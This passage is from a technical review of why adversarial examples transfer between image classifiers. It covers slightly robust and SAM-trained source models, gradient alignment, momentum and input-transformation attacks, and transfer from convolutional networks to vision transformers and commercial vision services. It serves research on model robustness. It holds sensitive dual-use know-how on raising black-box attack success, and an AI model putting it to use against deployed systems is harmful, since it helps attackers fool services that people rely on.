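*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports adversarial examples that also influence people who have only a short time to look. It argues that transfer between models suggests that perturbations carry information about the wrong class, and that perturbations optimised against many models at once develop features meaningful to people. The ensemble attacks on image-describing systems gave similar evidence. By the definition above, people should not notice non-robust features, so such examples probably transfer partly through robust features, which people can see. This makes them weaker evidence for shared patterns that are invisible to people.

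### Prediction or accommodation

The theory predicts that a new model should learn something about ordinary images from perturbations that transfer, but little from those that do not. An attack that transferred widely but from which a new model learned nothing would count against the theory. The results for Nakkiran's examples and for the version with random relabelling both matched the prediction, although these tests used only ResNets on CIFAR-10. The theory also successfully predicted the ranking of five architectures, but the evidence for this is weaker.

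The theory is much less useful for predicting how often examples transfer. Katzir and Elovici's examples rarely fooled other MNIST networks of the same design, while ordinary PGD reached the chosen class on a new ResNet-18 in more than half of Nakkiran's tests. Either result can be explained afterwards by saying that the networks shared few features or many. If two models make different mistakes, that can also be explained afterwards by saying that they weighted the features differently. To predict a rate, a researcher would have to measure the shared features without measuring transfer. Training the victim's architecture on the source's perturbations does this, but it takes more work than testing the examples on the victim directly.

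The formal definition is too broad to explain which features networks learn. Nakkiran points out that for every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that gives the same values on all real images but different values on inputs very close to them. Since the two are identical on the data, something about networks and their training must determine which one they learn. Ilyas and colleagues show that predictive but fragile patterns exist and that networks use them, but do not explain why separately trained networks so often learn the same ones. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

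## Source models trained to be slightly robust

Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, so it may change how much a source model has in common with its victim models. An early sign of this came from Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiments, where adversarial examples transferred about twice as well from the adversarially trained network to the ordinary one as in the other direction.

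Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested how strong this training should be. They used ten published ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, with training budgets from 0 (ordinary training) to 5 in Euclidean length. A budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, changes each pixel value by less than a tenth of a brightness level. The attack had a max-norm budget of 16/255, which allows a Euclidean length of about 24.

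### Success by training budget

Springer and colleagues gave each of 1,000 images a random target class and ran Zhao and colleagues' 300-iteration logit-loss attack, which includes random resizing. The table shows how often the victim models predicted the target class.

| Victim | Ordinary source | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight convolutional networks, average | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
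| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ResNet-50-v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Transfer attacks on convolutional networks succeeded most often when the source model was trained with a perturbation budget of about 0.1, and success kept falling as the budget rose beyond 1. But the two transformers were easier to fool with examples from the source trained at a budget of 1 than from the one trained at 0.1.

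The best training budget also depends on the attack. With cross-entropy instead of the logit loss, average success on the convolutional networks was 12.8% for the ordinary source, 53.5% for a budget of 0.1 and 61.2% for a budget of 1. Random resizing may also have changed which budget worked best, because Jiang and Chen found that it helps attacks on ordinary sources and hurts attacks on adversarially trained ones.

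When Springer and colleagues scored the same examples as untargeted attacks, counting any wrong answer as a success, slightly robust sources again did better on every convolutional network. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* reports that success also rose and then fell as the training budget grew in attacks on a commercial service, Alibaba Cloud, with an attack budget of 16/255. Untargeted success was 52.2% with an ordinary source, 82.6% with a training budget of 1 and 60.0% with a budget of 5. Targeted success for the same three sources was 6.4%, 13.8% and 5.0%.

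### The feature explanation

Springer and colleagues attribute the curve to the features each source uses. An ordinary network relies on many fragile features, and different networks seem to rely on different ones. Training against tiny perturbations removes the most fragile features, and those that remain overlap with the features of every victim. Training against larger perturbations also removes non-robust features that ordinary victims still depend on. An attack on such a source doesn't alter those features, so it has less effect on the victims.

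If this is right, a perturbation made on a slightly robust source should change the victim's internal features as well as its prediction. To test this, Springer and colleagues chose ten target images and 990 starting images. They perturbed each starting image until it produced nearly the same response in the source's last hidden layer as a target image did. They then ran the perturbed image and the target image through a victim model and measured the cosine similarity between its two responses.

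| Victim | Ordinary source | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 | Budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| ResNet-50-v2 | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.321 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.226 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

The cosine similarities rise and fall over roughly the same training budgets as targeted success. The ordinary source made EfficientNet-B4 return the chosen class 39.6% of the time while hardly reproducing the target's internal features. Springer and colleagues suggest that ordinary sources transfer through a few highly vulnerable features, while slightly robust sources change many features at once.

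The table has no control for unaltered images, so the rows are hard to compare. CLIP probably responds fairly similarly to any two photographs, which would explain its 0.529 for the ordinary source. That value cannot mean that features transferred well, because the ordinary source made CLIP return the chosen class only 0.4% of the time. The match between the two curves is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a perturbation that works better on the victim for any reason should change both the victim's hidden layer and its answer.

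### The smoothness explanation

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* attributes the rise to a smoother loss surface. It measures smoothness by σ, the largest curvature of the loss in any input direction, averaged over images. If an image sits at a minimum of the loss, the worst perturbation of length ε raises the loss by about

½σε²

Adversarial training lowers the loss on perturbed images, so it reduces σ. Real training images are rarely at an exact minimum of the loss, so the worst perturbation also raises the loss by ε‖g‖, where g is the input gradient. For small ε this term is usually the larger of the two, so training is close to penalising the length of the gradient directly.

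With less curvature, the gradient changes less along the attack's path, so the perturbation depends less on small irregularities in the source's loss.

Adversarial training also has a drawback, because it trains the source on perturbed images that were not in the victim's training data. The paper proposes that this difference makes the source's gradients less aligned with the victim's. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, curvature fell steeply at small perturbation budgets and then levelled off, while gradient alignment kept falling. At first the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of alignment, but later only the loss continues, which would produce a peak in transferability.

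Both explanations account for the fall in a similar way, since a very robust source has too little in common with ordinary victims, but they differ on the rise. If slightly robust networks shared more features with other networks, one might expect their gradients to align better. But the gradients of a ResNet-18 with a training budget of 0.01 had a cosine similarity of 0.139 with those of an ordinary VGG-16, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary ResNet-18. This counts against the simplest version of the feature explanation but does not rule it out, since alignment at the original image can predict transfer poorly.

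### Regularisation and data augmentation

If slight robustness helps because it smooths the source model, other ways of smoothing the model should help too. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* compares four. Two penalise input gradients, one using the gradient of the loss and the other the gradient of the logits. The third penalises the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The fourth, SAM, favours weights around which the loss is flat.

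The comparison also includes data augmentation, which alters the training images or labels. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels, and Cutout hides part of an image. Label smoothing moves some of the probability in each label from the true class to the others.

The table gives average success on four ordinary victims with plain PGD at 8/255. The augmentation rows use the weakest setting tested.

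| Source training | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNette, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.1% | 46.1% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial training | 86.9% | 60.3% | 58.1% |
| Penalty on loss gradients | 95.0% | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| Penalty on logit gradients | 94.1% | 77.7% | 69.8% |
| Penalty on weight gradients | 90.5% | 49.1% | 31.4% |
| SAM | 97.1% | 77.7% | 52.1% |
| SAM and penalty on logit gradients | 98.4% | 87.0% | 77.3% |
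| Cutout | 80.3% | 42.1% | 26.4% |
| Mixup | 59.9% | 21.2% | 17.5% |
| Label smoothing | 50.4% | 11.1% | 11.5% |
| CutMix | 48.1% | 12.9% | 13.8% |

Adversarial examples transferred better from networks trained with SAM or any of the gradient penalties than from ordinarily trained networks, but smoothness does not predict how these methods rank. The input-gradient penalties produced smoother networks than SAM, yet SAM did at least as well on CIFAR-10 and worse on ImageNette. SAM's advantage was in alignment, because only SAM produced networks whose gradients aligned better than an ordinary network's with those of networks trained in every other way. This fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that networks trained with SAM had fewer adversarial examples that left other copies of the network almost unaffected. Combining SAM with an input-gradient penalty made the source both smoother and better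 aligned.

Adversarial examples can transfer less well from a smoother source model. Label smoothing reduced curvature on both datasets, but the success rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 46.1% to 11.1%. The methods that change labels damaged gradient alignment most, while Cutout, which doesn't change them, did little harm at its weakest setting.

Gradient alignment can also be a misleading predictor of transfer. Against a VGG-16 trained with Mixup, a source also trained with Mixup had a gradient cosine of 0.160, compared with 0.038 for the ordinary source. But its adversarial examples fooled the VGG-16 only 54.4% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the ordinary source.

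### Accuracy, size and stage of training

Across all these sources, the correlation between gradient alignment and untargeted success ranged from 0.59 to 0.92, depending on the victim and the attack budget. For smoothness, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.77. Together, the two measures accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success. On CIFAR-10, alignment mattered less and smoothness more as the attack budget grew, as one would expect if the gradient can change more over a longer path.

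An attacker can measure smoothness on the source model alone but needs the victim's gradients to measure alignment. As a practical substitute, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* proposes that attackers compare their own differently trained models and choose a training method that produces gradients well aligned with those of all the others.

The source's accuracy predicted transfer poorly, with correlations between −0.26 and 0.29. The researchers deliberately kept the regularised models above 90% accuracy, so this shows only that a few points of accuracy matter little, not that an inaccurate source would work. A vision transformer trained from scratch with SAM had 80.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.5% for the usual version, which had more training data and strong augmentation. The SAM model was still the better source for all six victims, and raised success on DenseNet-121 from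 37.6% to 69.9%.

The evidence on size and depth is mixed. Demontis and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found that examples from simpler source models transfer better on digits. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (Ma, Farahmand and colleagues, 2023) used PGD at 4/255 to generate ImageNet examples from ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers. DenseNet-121 misclassified 48.6%, 50.6% and 49.9% of them, respectively, so depth made almost no difference. Among three sizes of vision transformer, the smallest was the best source for most convolutional victims, but only by a few percentage points.

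Fine-tuning a source model can raise or lower transfer, depending on how the model was first trained. One method fine-tunes a trained network at a high, constant learning rate, saves several sets of weights along the way and attacks them all. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* found that this raised an ordinary source's targeted success rate on DenseNet-121 from 36.4% to 53.4% at 4/255. For a source trained with SAM, it lowered the rate from 55.8% to 51.3%, even though the attack used several models instead of one.

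### Fine-tuning a source to agree with a second model

Ma and colleagues changed the source more directly, by fine-tuning it for one epoch (a single pass through the training data) to match the class probabilities of a second network, called the witness. They did not use the victim in this training. The table shows the error of one victim, DenseNet-121, on PGD examples at 4/255.

| Source | Witness | Error before fine-tuning | Error after |
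|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | 50.6% | 78.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Another ResNet-50 | 50.6% | 59.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 50.6% | 37.8% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | 22.0% | 38.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-T/16 (a smaller transformer) | 22.0% | 33.3% |

Source models produced more transferable adversarial examples when the witness model they imitated was smaller. Ma and colleagues suggest that a small network lacks the capacity to learn faint patterns that people cannot see, so a source that imitates it shifts towards patterns that most networks share. Convolutional sources mostly got worse after imitating a transformer, while the transformer source improved with every witness.

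The changes in error are more informative than the levels. Before fine-tuning, every victim's error was at least 17%, even for the most dissimilar pairs, whereas Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured only 1.4% when they transferred PGD examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 to a vision transformer at the same budget.

Fine-tuning also smoothed the source, reducing the average length of ResNet-50's input gradient from 0.056 to 0.032 on clean images and from 0.453 to 0.171 on adversarial ones. Ma and colleagues attribute this to training on probabilities instead of a single correct class. Label smoothing also trains on probabilities, but it made sources worse. The results probably differ because a witness's probabilities reflect which classes the witness treats as similar, while label smoothing gives every wrong class the same probability.

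In a separate test, fine-tuning ResNet-50 to imitate the witness worked better than attacking the witness together with the original ResNet-50. Examples made on the fine-tuned model alone fooled DenseNet-121 92.5% of the time, compared with 85.4% for an ensemble attack on the original ResNet-50 and ResNet-18.

### Robust sources against robust victims

Most of these victims had ordinary training. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) also tested adversarially trained victims in *Defense That Attacks*. They adversarially trained 36 architectures with a max-norm budget of 2/255 and compared them with ordinary versions. The transfer test used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as victims, each in both versions. The attack had a budget of 16/255 and averaged gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph. The table gives the victims' remaining accuracy on 2,000 images,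 so lower accuracy means stronger transfer.

| Source | Ordinary victims | Robust victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Replacing an ordinary source with a robust one lowered accuracy by 6 points for ordinary victims and 35 for robust victims. The 13.2% figure somewhat overstates the robust victims' weakness, because they classified only about 59% to 69% of clean images correctly. The comparison within that column is still fair, since the victims are the same. The small effect on ordinary victims may mean that these sources were past the level of robustness at which transfer is most successful. A max-norm budget of 2/255 allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to about 3, where Springer and colleagues had already seen success decline.

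Awad and colleagues propose that robust networks share weaknesses in the meaningful parts of an image, such as an ostrich's head and legs, because they all attend to those parts. Their evidence is a few maps of which pixels influenced a network's answer. In July 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested a similar idea quantitatively. They marked each pixel value by whether raising it would increase the loss, decrease it or hardly affect it, then compared the maps of different networks. The maps of ordinary classifiers had almost nothing in common, while those of four robust classifiers with different architectures were consistently similar.

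Adversarial examples made with plain PGD at 16/255 on Wang, Zheng and colleagues' robust Swin-B transformer fooled four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% for examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50. The difference can't be attributed to robustness alone, because the two source models also had different architectures and one of the four target classifiers was itself a Swin-B.

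At 4/255 the effect was much smaller. Examples made on a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time, and examples made on the ordinary model fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time. Among the four robust classifiers, transfer averaged 5.8% and never exceeded 13.6%, compared with an average of 37.2% at 16/255. Even direct attacks at 4/255 fooled these classifiers only 14% to 42% of the time, so the low transfer rates among them are partly due to their resistance to any attack.

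Higher rates in the same study came from systems that shared components. An attack at 4/255 fooled classifiers protected by eight different image-cleaning methods, along with an unprotected one, 80.4% of the time on average. All of them used the same ResNet-50 classifier, which the attacker had full access to. Attacks also transferred well, relative to direct attacks, between three robust image encoders for a question-answering system, but all three were fine-tuned from CLIP. These results matter for security because real products often share components, but they are weak evidence about independently trained models.

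### What published robust models give an attacker

Adversarial training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, and researchers publish the resulting networks, which attackers can also use. Springer and colleagues ran all their ImageNet attacks from downloaded networks, and Awad and colleagues released their 36 networks. Awad and colleagues warn that a defence which protects one model may therefore make others easier to attack, and recommend testing how well a robust model works as a source before relying on it.

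Withholding robust models would do little to protect ordinary victim models, because attackers can improve their source models without a published robust one. Combining SAM with a gradient penalty produced a better source than adversarial training on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. Another method, fine-tuning a source to agree with a smaller network, takes one pass through the data.

Adversarial examples from ordinary source models transfer poorly to robust victims. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* reports a CIFAR-10 test in which examples from an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled an adversarially trained VGG-16 22.5% of the time. Training the source with SAM and a penalty on logit gradients raised this to 47.1%, and giving it the same adversarial training as the victim raised it to 69.6%. A published robust model is therefore most useful to an attacker whose victim had similar training.

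## Transfer from convolutional networks to vision transformers

An attacker with an ordinary source model can improve transfer by changing the attack instead of retraining the model. The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues shows how much this helps when the source and victim have different architectures.

A convolutional network's first layers compare only neighbouring pixels, and later layers combine these local patterns into larger ones. In a vision transformer, each attention layer lets every image patch use information from every other patch, so opposite corners of the image can affect each other even in the first layer.

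The benchmark's untargeted tests use 1,000 images, ResNet-50 as the source model and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Iterative attacks take ten steps of 1.6/255. The victim models are three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defended systems. In the table, MI-FGSM adds momentum to I-FGSM, DIM also resizes and pads the image at random, GRA averages gradients from several nearby images, and OPS combines image transformations with random perturbations.

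| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin (transformer) | ViT (transformer) | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 19.4% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 28.1% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| DIM | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 45.3% | 27.5% | 41.4% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 70.9% | 46.3% | 49.7% |
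| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

I-FGSM fools its source model almost every time but has the lowest transfer rate on every victim model. All six attacks fool ViT less often than any other ordinary victim, but the gap between ViT and VGG-16 shrinks from 43 percentage points with MI-FGSM to 8 with OPS. A weak attack's low transfer rate is therefore poor evidence that convolutional networks and vision transformers have different weaknesses.

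### Why more steps can transfer less

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already found that one-step examples transfer better than iterative ones. They compared four Inception networks on ImageNet, two of which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. They counted only examples that fooled the source network and were made from images it had classified correctly. Between those two networks, 56% of FGSM examples transferred, compared with 46% for the ordinary iterative attack. Another iterative attack, which targeted the class to which the source assigned the lowest probability, fooled the source more than 99% of the time, but only 13% of its examples transferred. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source's particular weights, but they did not test this.

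The paper's counting rule made the one-step attack, FGSM, look better than it was. Over all images, the victim's error was 52% under FGSM and 51% under the iterative attack. The source misclassified about 22% of clean images, 65% under FGSM and 78% under the iterative attack, so the attacks caused new errors on about 43% and 56% of images. Multiplying these shares by the transfer rates gives 24% and 26%, which are nearly equal. FGSM probably succeeds mostly on images that are easy to misclassify, and those are also more likely to fool another network.

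This kind of selection can't explain the result in the newer benchmark, which counts every image and where FGSM still leads on VGG-16 by 54.6% to 36.5%. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested 306 source-victim pairs drawn from 18 ImageNet networks and also found that FGSM transferred at least as well as I-FGSM. Fewer iterations usually gave better transfer.

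An iterative attack keeps raising the source network's loss after that network misclassifies the image. The later steps can exploit small irregularities in the source's loss surface that another network may not share. FGSM takes one long step from the original image, so it cannot adapt to these irregularities.

The iterative perturbation may also be smaller. With ten steps of 1.6 brightness levels, a pixel value reaches the limit of 16 only if every step goes in the same direction. If seven steps go up and three go down, the value ends 6.4 levels from where it began. FGSM moves every value by the full 16, except where that would leave the valid range. Part of FGSM's advantage may come from this larger change, especially on a sensitive victim model. FGSM fooled VGG-16 more often than it fooled its own source, ResNet-50, which suggests that its success did not depend mainly on weaknesses specific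 to ResNet-50.

### Momentum, varied inputs and averaged gradients

Momentum makes successive steps agree more often. The attack keeps a running total of gradients,

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL/‖∇ₓL‖₁

and follows the signs of this total instead of the signs of the latest gradient. The number μ sets how much of the past to keep, and dividing by the sum of absolute values stops one large gradient from dominating. Suppose that one pixel value's scaled gradient is 3, then −1, then 2. I-FGSM moves the value up, down and up, for a net change of one step. With μ = 1 the totals are 3, 2 and 4, so the value moves up three times. A direction that keeps recurring along the path is less likely to be an irregularity at one point, and the perturbation also uses more of its budget.

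Momentum attacks can still overfit. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* that these attacks reached their best transfer within ten iterations and could then get worse, while attacks that vary the input needed more iterations. A limit of ten iterations therefore suits momentum attacks better than some others.

Varying the input makes the perturbation work on many versions of the image. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

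average over T of L(T(x + δ), y)

where T is a random transformation, such as resizing and padding, that leaves the true class unchanged. Gu and colleagues describe the cost, which is that applying the transformation more often improves transfer but slightly lowers success on the source.

The ranking of attack methods can depend on how many transformed copies of the image each method uses per step. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared random resizing with VT, which adds random noise, using Inception-v3 to attack ResNet-50. VT with 20 copies succeeded 68.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for resizing with one copy, but resizing reached 76.5% when it also used 20. With five copies each, they found resizing far better than Admix, which blends in a little of another image. Wang, Ge and colleagues instead found Admix better, at 79.9% on VGG-16 compared with 71.0% for resizing.

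GRA averages gradients over nearby images and takes smaller steps at pixels where the update direction keeps flipping. Wu and colleagues had found that this averaging aligns the gradients better with the victim model's. Compared with MI-FGSM, GRA raised the success rate on ViT from 14.5% to 46.3% and lowered it on the source model from 99.9% to 97.5%. Both changes would be expected from an attack that fits its source model less closely.

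GRA also computes several gradients for every one that MI-FGSM computes, so the comparison between them is unequal. The two may also differ in how visibly they change the image. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that, under the same pixel limit, almost every transfer attack was more visible than plain PGD on five measures of image quality. Some of the gain over plain iteration may therefore come from altering the image more.

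### What the benchmark's rates include

Wang, Ge and colleagues average each attack's success rate over all 13 systems, including the source network that supplied the gradients. FGSM averages 30.3% and I-FGSM 27.7%. Without the source, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%. I-FGSM's published average overstates how well it transfers because it includes a 99.6% success rate on the source.

I-FGSM appears to fool the adversarially trained network more often than the undefended VGG-16 (39.7% vs. 36.5%) because the benchmark counts every wrong label as a success. The adversarially trained network's error rate stays near 40% from FGSM to DIM, which suggests that the attack doesn't cause most of these errors. VGG-16's error rate, by contrast, nearly doubles between I-FGSM and DIM.

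The benchmark's tables do not include this network's error on clean images, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues published error rates on both clean and adversarial images for another adversarially trained network. The attacks had almost no net effect on that network, which misclassified 22.2% of clean images, 22.1% of PGD examples and 22.6% of examples made with momentum.

If plain I-FGSM is equally ineffective in the newer benchmark, the victim would misclassify about 40% of the images without any attack. On that assumption, GRA caused new errors on about 10% of all images, or 17% of those the victim had classified correctly. OPS caused errors on about 35% of the correctly classified images. The stronger attacks transfer to the adversarially trained network, but less than their headline success rates suggest.

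The same problem affects the lowest rates for ViT. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues chose images that four convolutional networks all classified correctly, but the ViT they tested still misclassified 5.3% of the clean images. If the benchmark's ViT has a similar error rate, most of I-FGSM's 7.5% comes from ordinary errors too.

### Different results from the same architecture

Independent tests found much more transfer from ResNet-50 than the newer benchmark did. With PGD at 16/255, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues fooled VGG-19 on 72.7% of images, Inception-v3 on 43.6% and ViT on 21.2%. The corresponding I-FGSM rates in the newer benchmark, with VGG-16 in place of VGG-19, are 36.5%, 17.7% and 7.5%. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* reports 23.8% from ResNet-50 to ViT at nearly the same budget, which is the highest rate among FGSM, PGD and a momentum attack. It used only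 images that both networks had classified correctly. Differences in which images were counted can't explain why the newer rates are lower, because including images the target misclassifies without an attack would raise them.

The source models were probably different. FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 in the 2021 paper on 88.2% of images, but the one in the newer benchmark on only 49.2%. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that recently published ResNet weights were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust, and they recommend using them. If they followed their own advice, their source was trained on more heavily altered images than older ResNets were. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* found that some kinds of augmentation, such as Mixup and CutMix, make a model a much worse source. A newer training recipe could therefore explain much of the gap, and perhaps some of the benchmark's low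 targeted rates.

The victim model's version may matter too. Both studies tested the same generator-based attack, called CDA in one and CDTP in the other. Its success rate on a VGG network was 99.2% in both, but on ViT it was 82.1% in the earlier study and 38.3% in the later one. Different ViT weights or different images for training the generator could explain the gap on ViT. Naming the source and target architectures, such as ResNet-50 and ViT, is not enough to determine a transfer rate, even when the perturbation budget is also stated.

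Tests on commercial services give a rougher comparison. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues reported success rates against Google Cloud Vision of 55% for PGD, 65% for random resizing and 94% for the best generator. All the rates are whole percentages, which suggests a test on about 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little. The attacks also ranked differently than on ImageNet networks. AA, an attack that changes a network's internal features, succeeded less often than PGD on DenseNet-121 (61.8% versus 79.6%) but more often on Google's service (67% versus 55%).

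Mao and colleagues (2022) ran a larger study of commercial services, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues point out that it covered only attacks published before 2017, such as FGSM. The study therefore can't show whether newer attacks' large gains on public networks carry over to private ones.

### From transformers to convolutional networks

Transfer is stronger in the opposite direction, from transformers to convolutional networks. In the 2021 tests, examples made on ViT-B-16, a medium-sized ViT with 16-pixel patches, fooled ResNet-50 on 44.0% of images, compared with 23.8% the other way. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found the same asymmetry and linked it to high-frequency patterns, meaning fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. Transformers rely less on such detail, so a perturbation computed on a convolutional network may consist partly of detail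 that a transformer ignores. A perturbation computed on a transformer should contain more of the coarser patterns that both kinds of network use.

Wang, Ge and colleagues used ViT as a source only for attacks designed for transformers. The table compares three of these attacks with three that used ResNet-50 as the source. The convolutional victims are VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, and the transformer victims are PiT, Visformer and Swin.

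| Source and attack | Three convolutional victims, average | Three transformer victims, average |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-50, GRA | 83.3% | 68.6% |
| ResNet-50, OPS | 98.7% | 96.2% |
| ViT, PNAPA | 62.0% | 59.6% |
| ViT, TGR | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| ViT, LL2S | 86.8% | 85.8% |

Examples made on ViT fooled convolutional networks slightly more often than transformers with all three attacks, which is the opposite of what we would expect if examples transferred best within an architecture family. One likely reason is that VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 are easy to fool with examples from any source, and they may also make more errors without an attack. That would widen the gap when the source is ResNet-50 and hide better transfer to transformers when the source is ViT. The table can't show how large each effect is because its two halves use different attacks.

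*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) introduces PNAPA, an attack built to transfer between models. PNAPA ignores the gradient through the attention units and changes only some of the patches at each step, to avoid overfitting. After testing the attack on eight transformers and seven convolutional networks, the paper concludes that the features of the two families are more similar than one might suspect. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, by contrast, calls transfer between the families unexpectedly low, based on tests with standard attacks.

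An experiment in the latter paper supports the idea that the two families share weaknesses that standard attacks miss. It combined a large ViT with a large convolutional network called BiT, choosing one of them at random to classify each image. Ordinary adversarial examples made on the ViT fooled BiT 26.3% of the time, and those made on BiT fooled the ViT 13.5% of the time. An attack that added the two networks' gradients, weighting the transformer's by a map of its attention, fooled the randomly chosen network 91.8% of the time. For the average over two networks to be that high, at least 83% of the examples must have fooled both, so a small perturbation effective against both networks existed for the large majority of images. The result does not demonstrate transfer, because the attacker used both networks' gradients.

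### Architecture, training data or training recipe

Su and colleagues concluded that most examples transfer only within an architecture family. Using I-FGSM, they found transfer rates close to 100% among ResNets of different depths, among DenseNets and among VGG networks, while rates to other families could be much lower. Family made a clear difference even at their largest perturbation limit, which was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 brightness levels, nearly five times the 16 used in later benchmarks.

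VGG was the exception, as examples made on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred well to every other family. Su and colleagues attributed this to VGG's simple convolutional design. By contrast, Wu and colleagues had found VGG-13 a poor source against DenseNet-121, and Zhao, Liu and Larson's targeted attacks transferred badly from VGG-16. Su and colleagues' larger budget may explain part of this disagreement. They also observed that the best source family could change with the attack.

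Networks from one family usually share their training data and much of their training recipe, so these comparisons do not isolate architecture. BiT helps separate the effects of architecture and training. It is a ResNet-type convolutional network, but like ViT it trains first on a much larger collection of images and then on the smaller dataset used in the test. The 2021 paper gives these rates for the smaller BiT, with ResNet-50 as the ordinary network on ImageNet and ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10.

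| Source and victim | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| BiT to ordinary ResNet | 24.7% | 7.0% |
| BiT to ViT-B-16 | 9.8% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet to BiT | 55.3% | 22.5% |
| ViT-B-16 to BiT | 40.8% | 43.4% |

On ImageNet, BiT shared more weaknesses with the ordinary ResNet, which has a similar architecture, than with ViT. On CIFAR-10 it shared more with ViT, which had the same kind of pretraining. The ordinary ResNets for CIFAR-10 are much smaller than BiT and had no such pretraining, so they differed from BiT in both design and data more than the ImageNet ResNet did.

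Differences in training can reduce transfer about as much as differences in architecture. Adversarial examples transferred between two ordinary ImageNet ResNets 87% to 89% of the time. The rates fell to 25% and 55% between ResNet-50 and BiT, and to 24% and 44% between ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. These tests can't separate the effect of training data from that of the training recipe, because BiT differs from an ordinary ResNet in both. The two very different ResNet-50s suggest that the recipe alone can matter a great deal, since both had the same architecture and were trained on ImageNet.

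Shared training can also make networks less independent than they appear. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples transferred between two copies of BiT 100% of the time, and between two copies of ResNet-56 85.9%. If both BiT copies started from the same published weights, as is common for networks that are pretrained and then fine-tuned, they shared most of their training.

Image size can also affect transfer. Examples made on ViT-B-16 fooled a larger ViT on 89.1% of images when its input was 224 pixels wide, but on only 39.6% when its input was 512 pixels wide. Su and colleagues found that resizing an adversarial example can greatly reduce transfer, so they cropped or padded images instead. Some of the low transfer rates between families may therefore come from resizing, which damages the perturbation before the victim processes the image.

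A source and victim also don't need to give similar outputs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues measured how far the output features of six versions of ResNet-50 were from those of DenseNet-121. The furthest version, which an attack called IAA had modified to improve transfer, classified only 34.9% of clean images correctly but was the best source of the six. Its examples fooled DenseNet-121 99.5% of the time, compared with 79.6% for examples from the unmodified network.

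## Small networks that store more features than they have dimensions

Superposition may explain why separately trained networks so often learn the same non-robust features. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers think each feature, such as fur or a wheel, corresponds to a direction in that space:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

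Here h is the layer's output, vⱼ is the direction for feature j, and aⱼ is how strongly that feature is present.

A space with m dimensions can have at most m perpendicular directions. A network in superposition stores more than m features, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Activating one feature therefore slightly changes the apparent strength of others, an effect called interference. Interference does little harm when only a few features are active at once, as on most ordinary inputs. But an attacker can change many features slightly so that their interference adds up.

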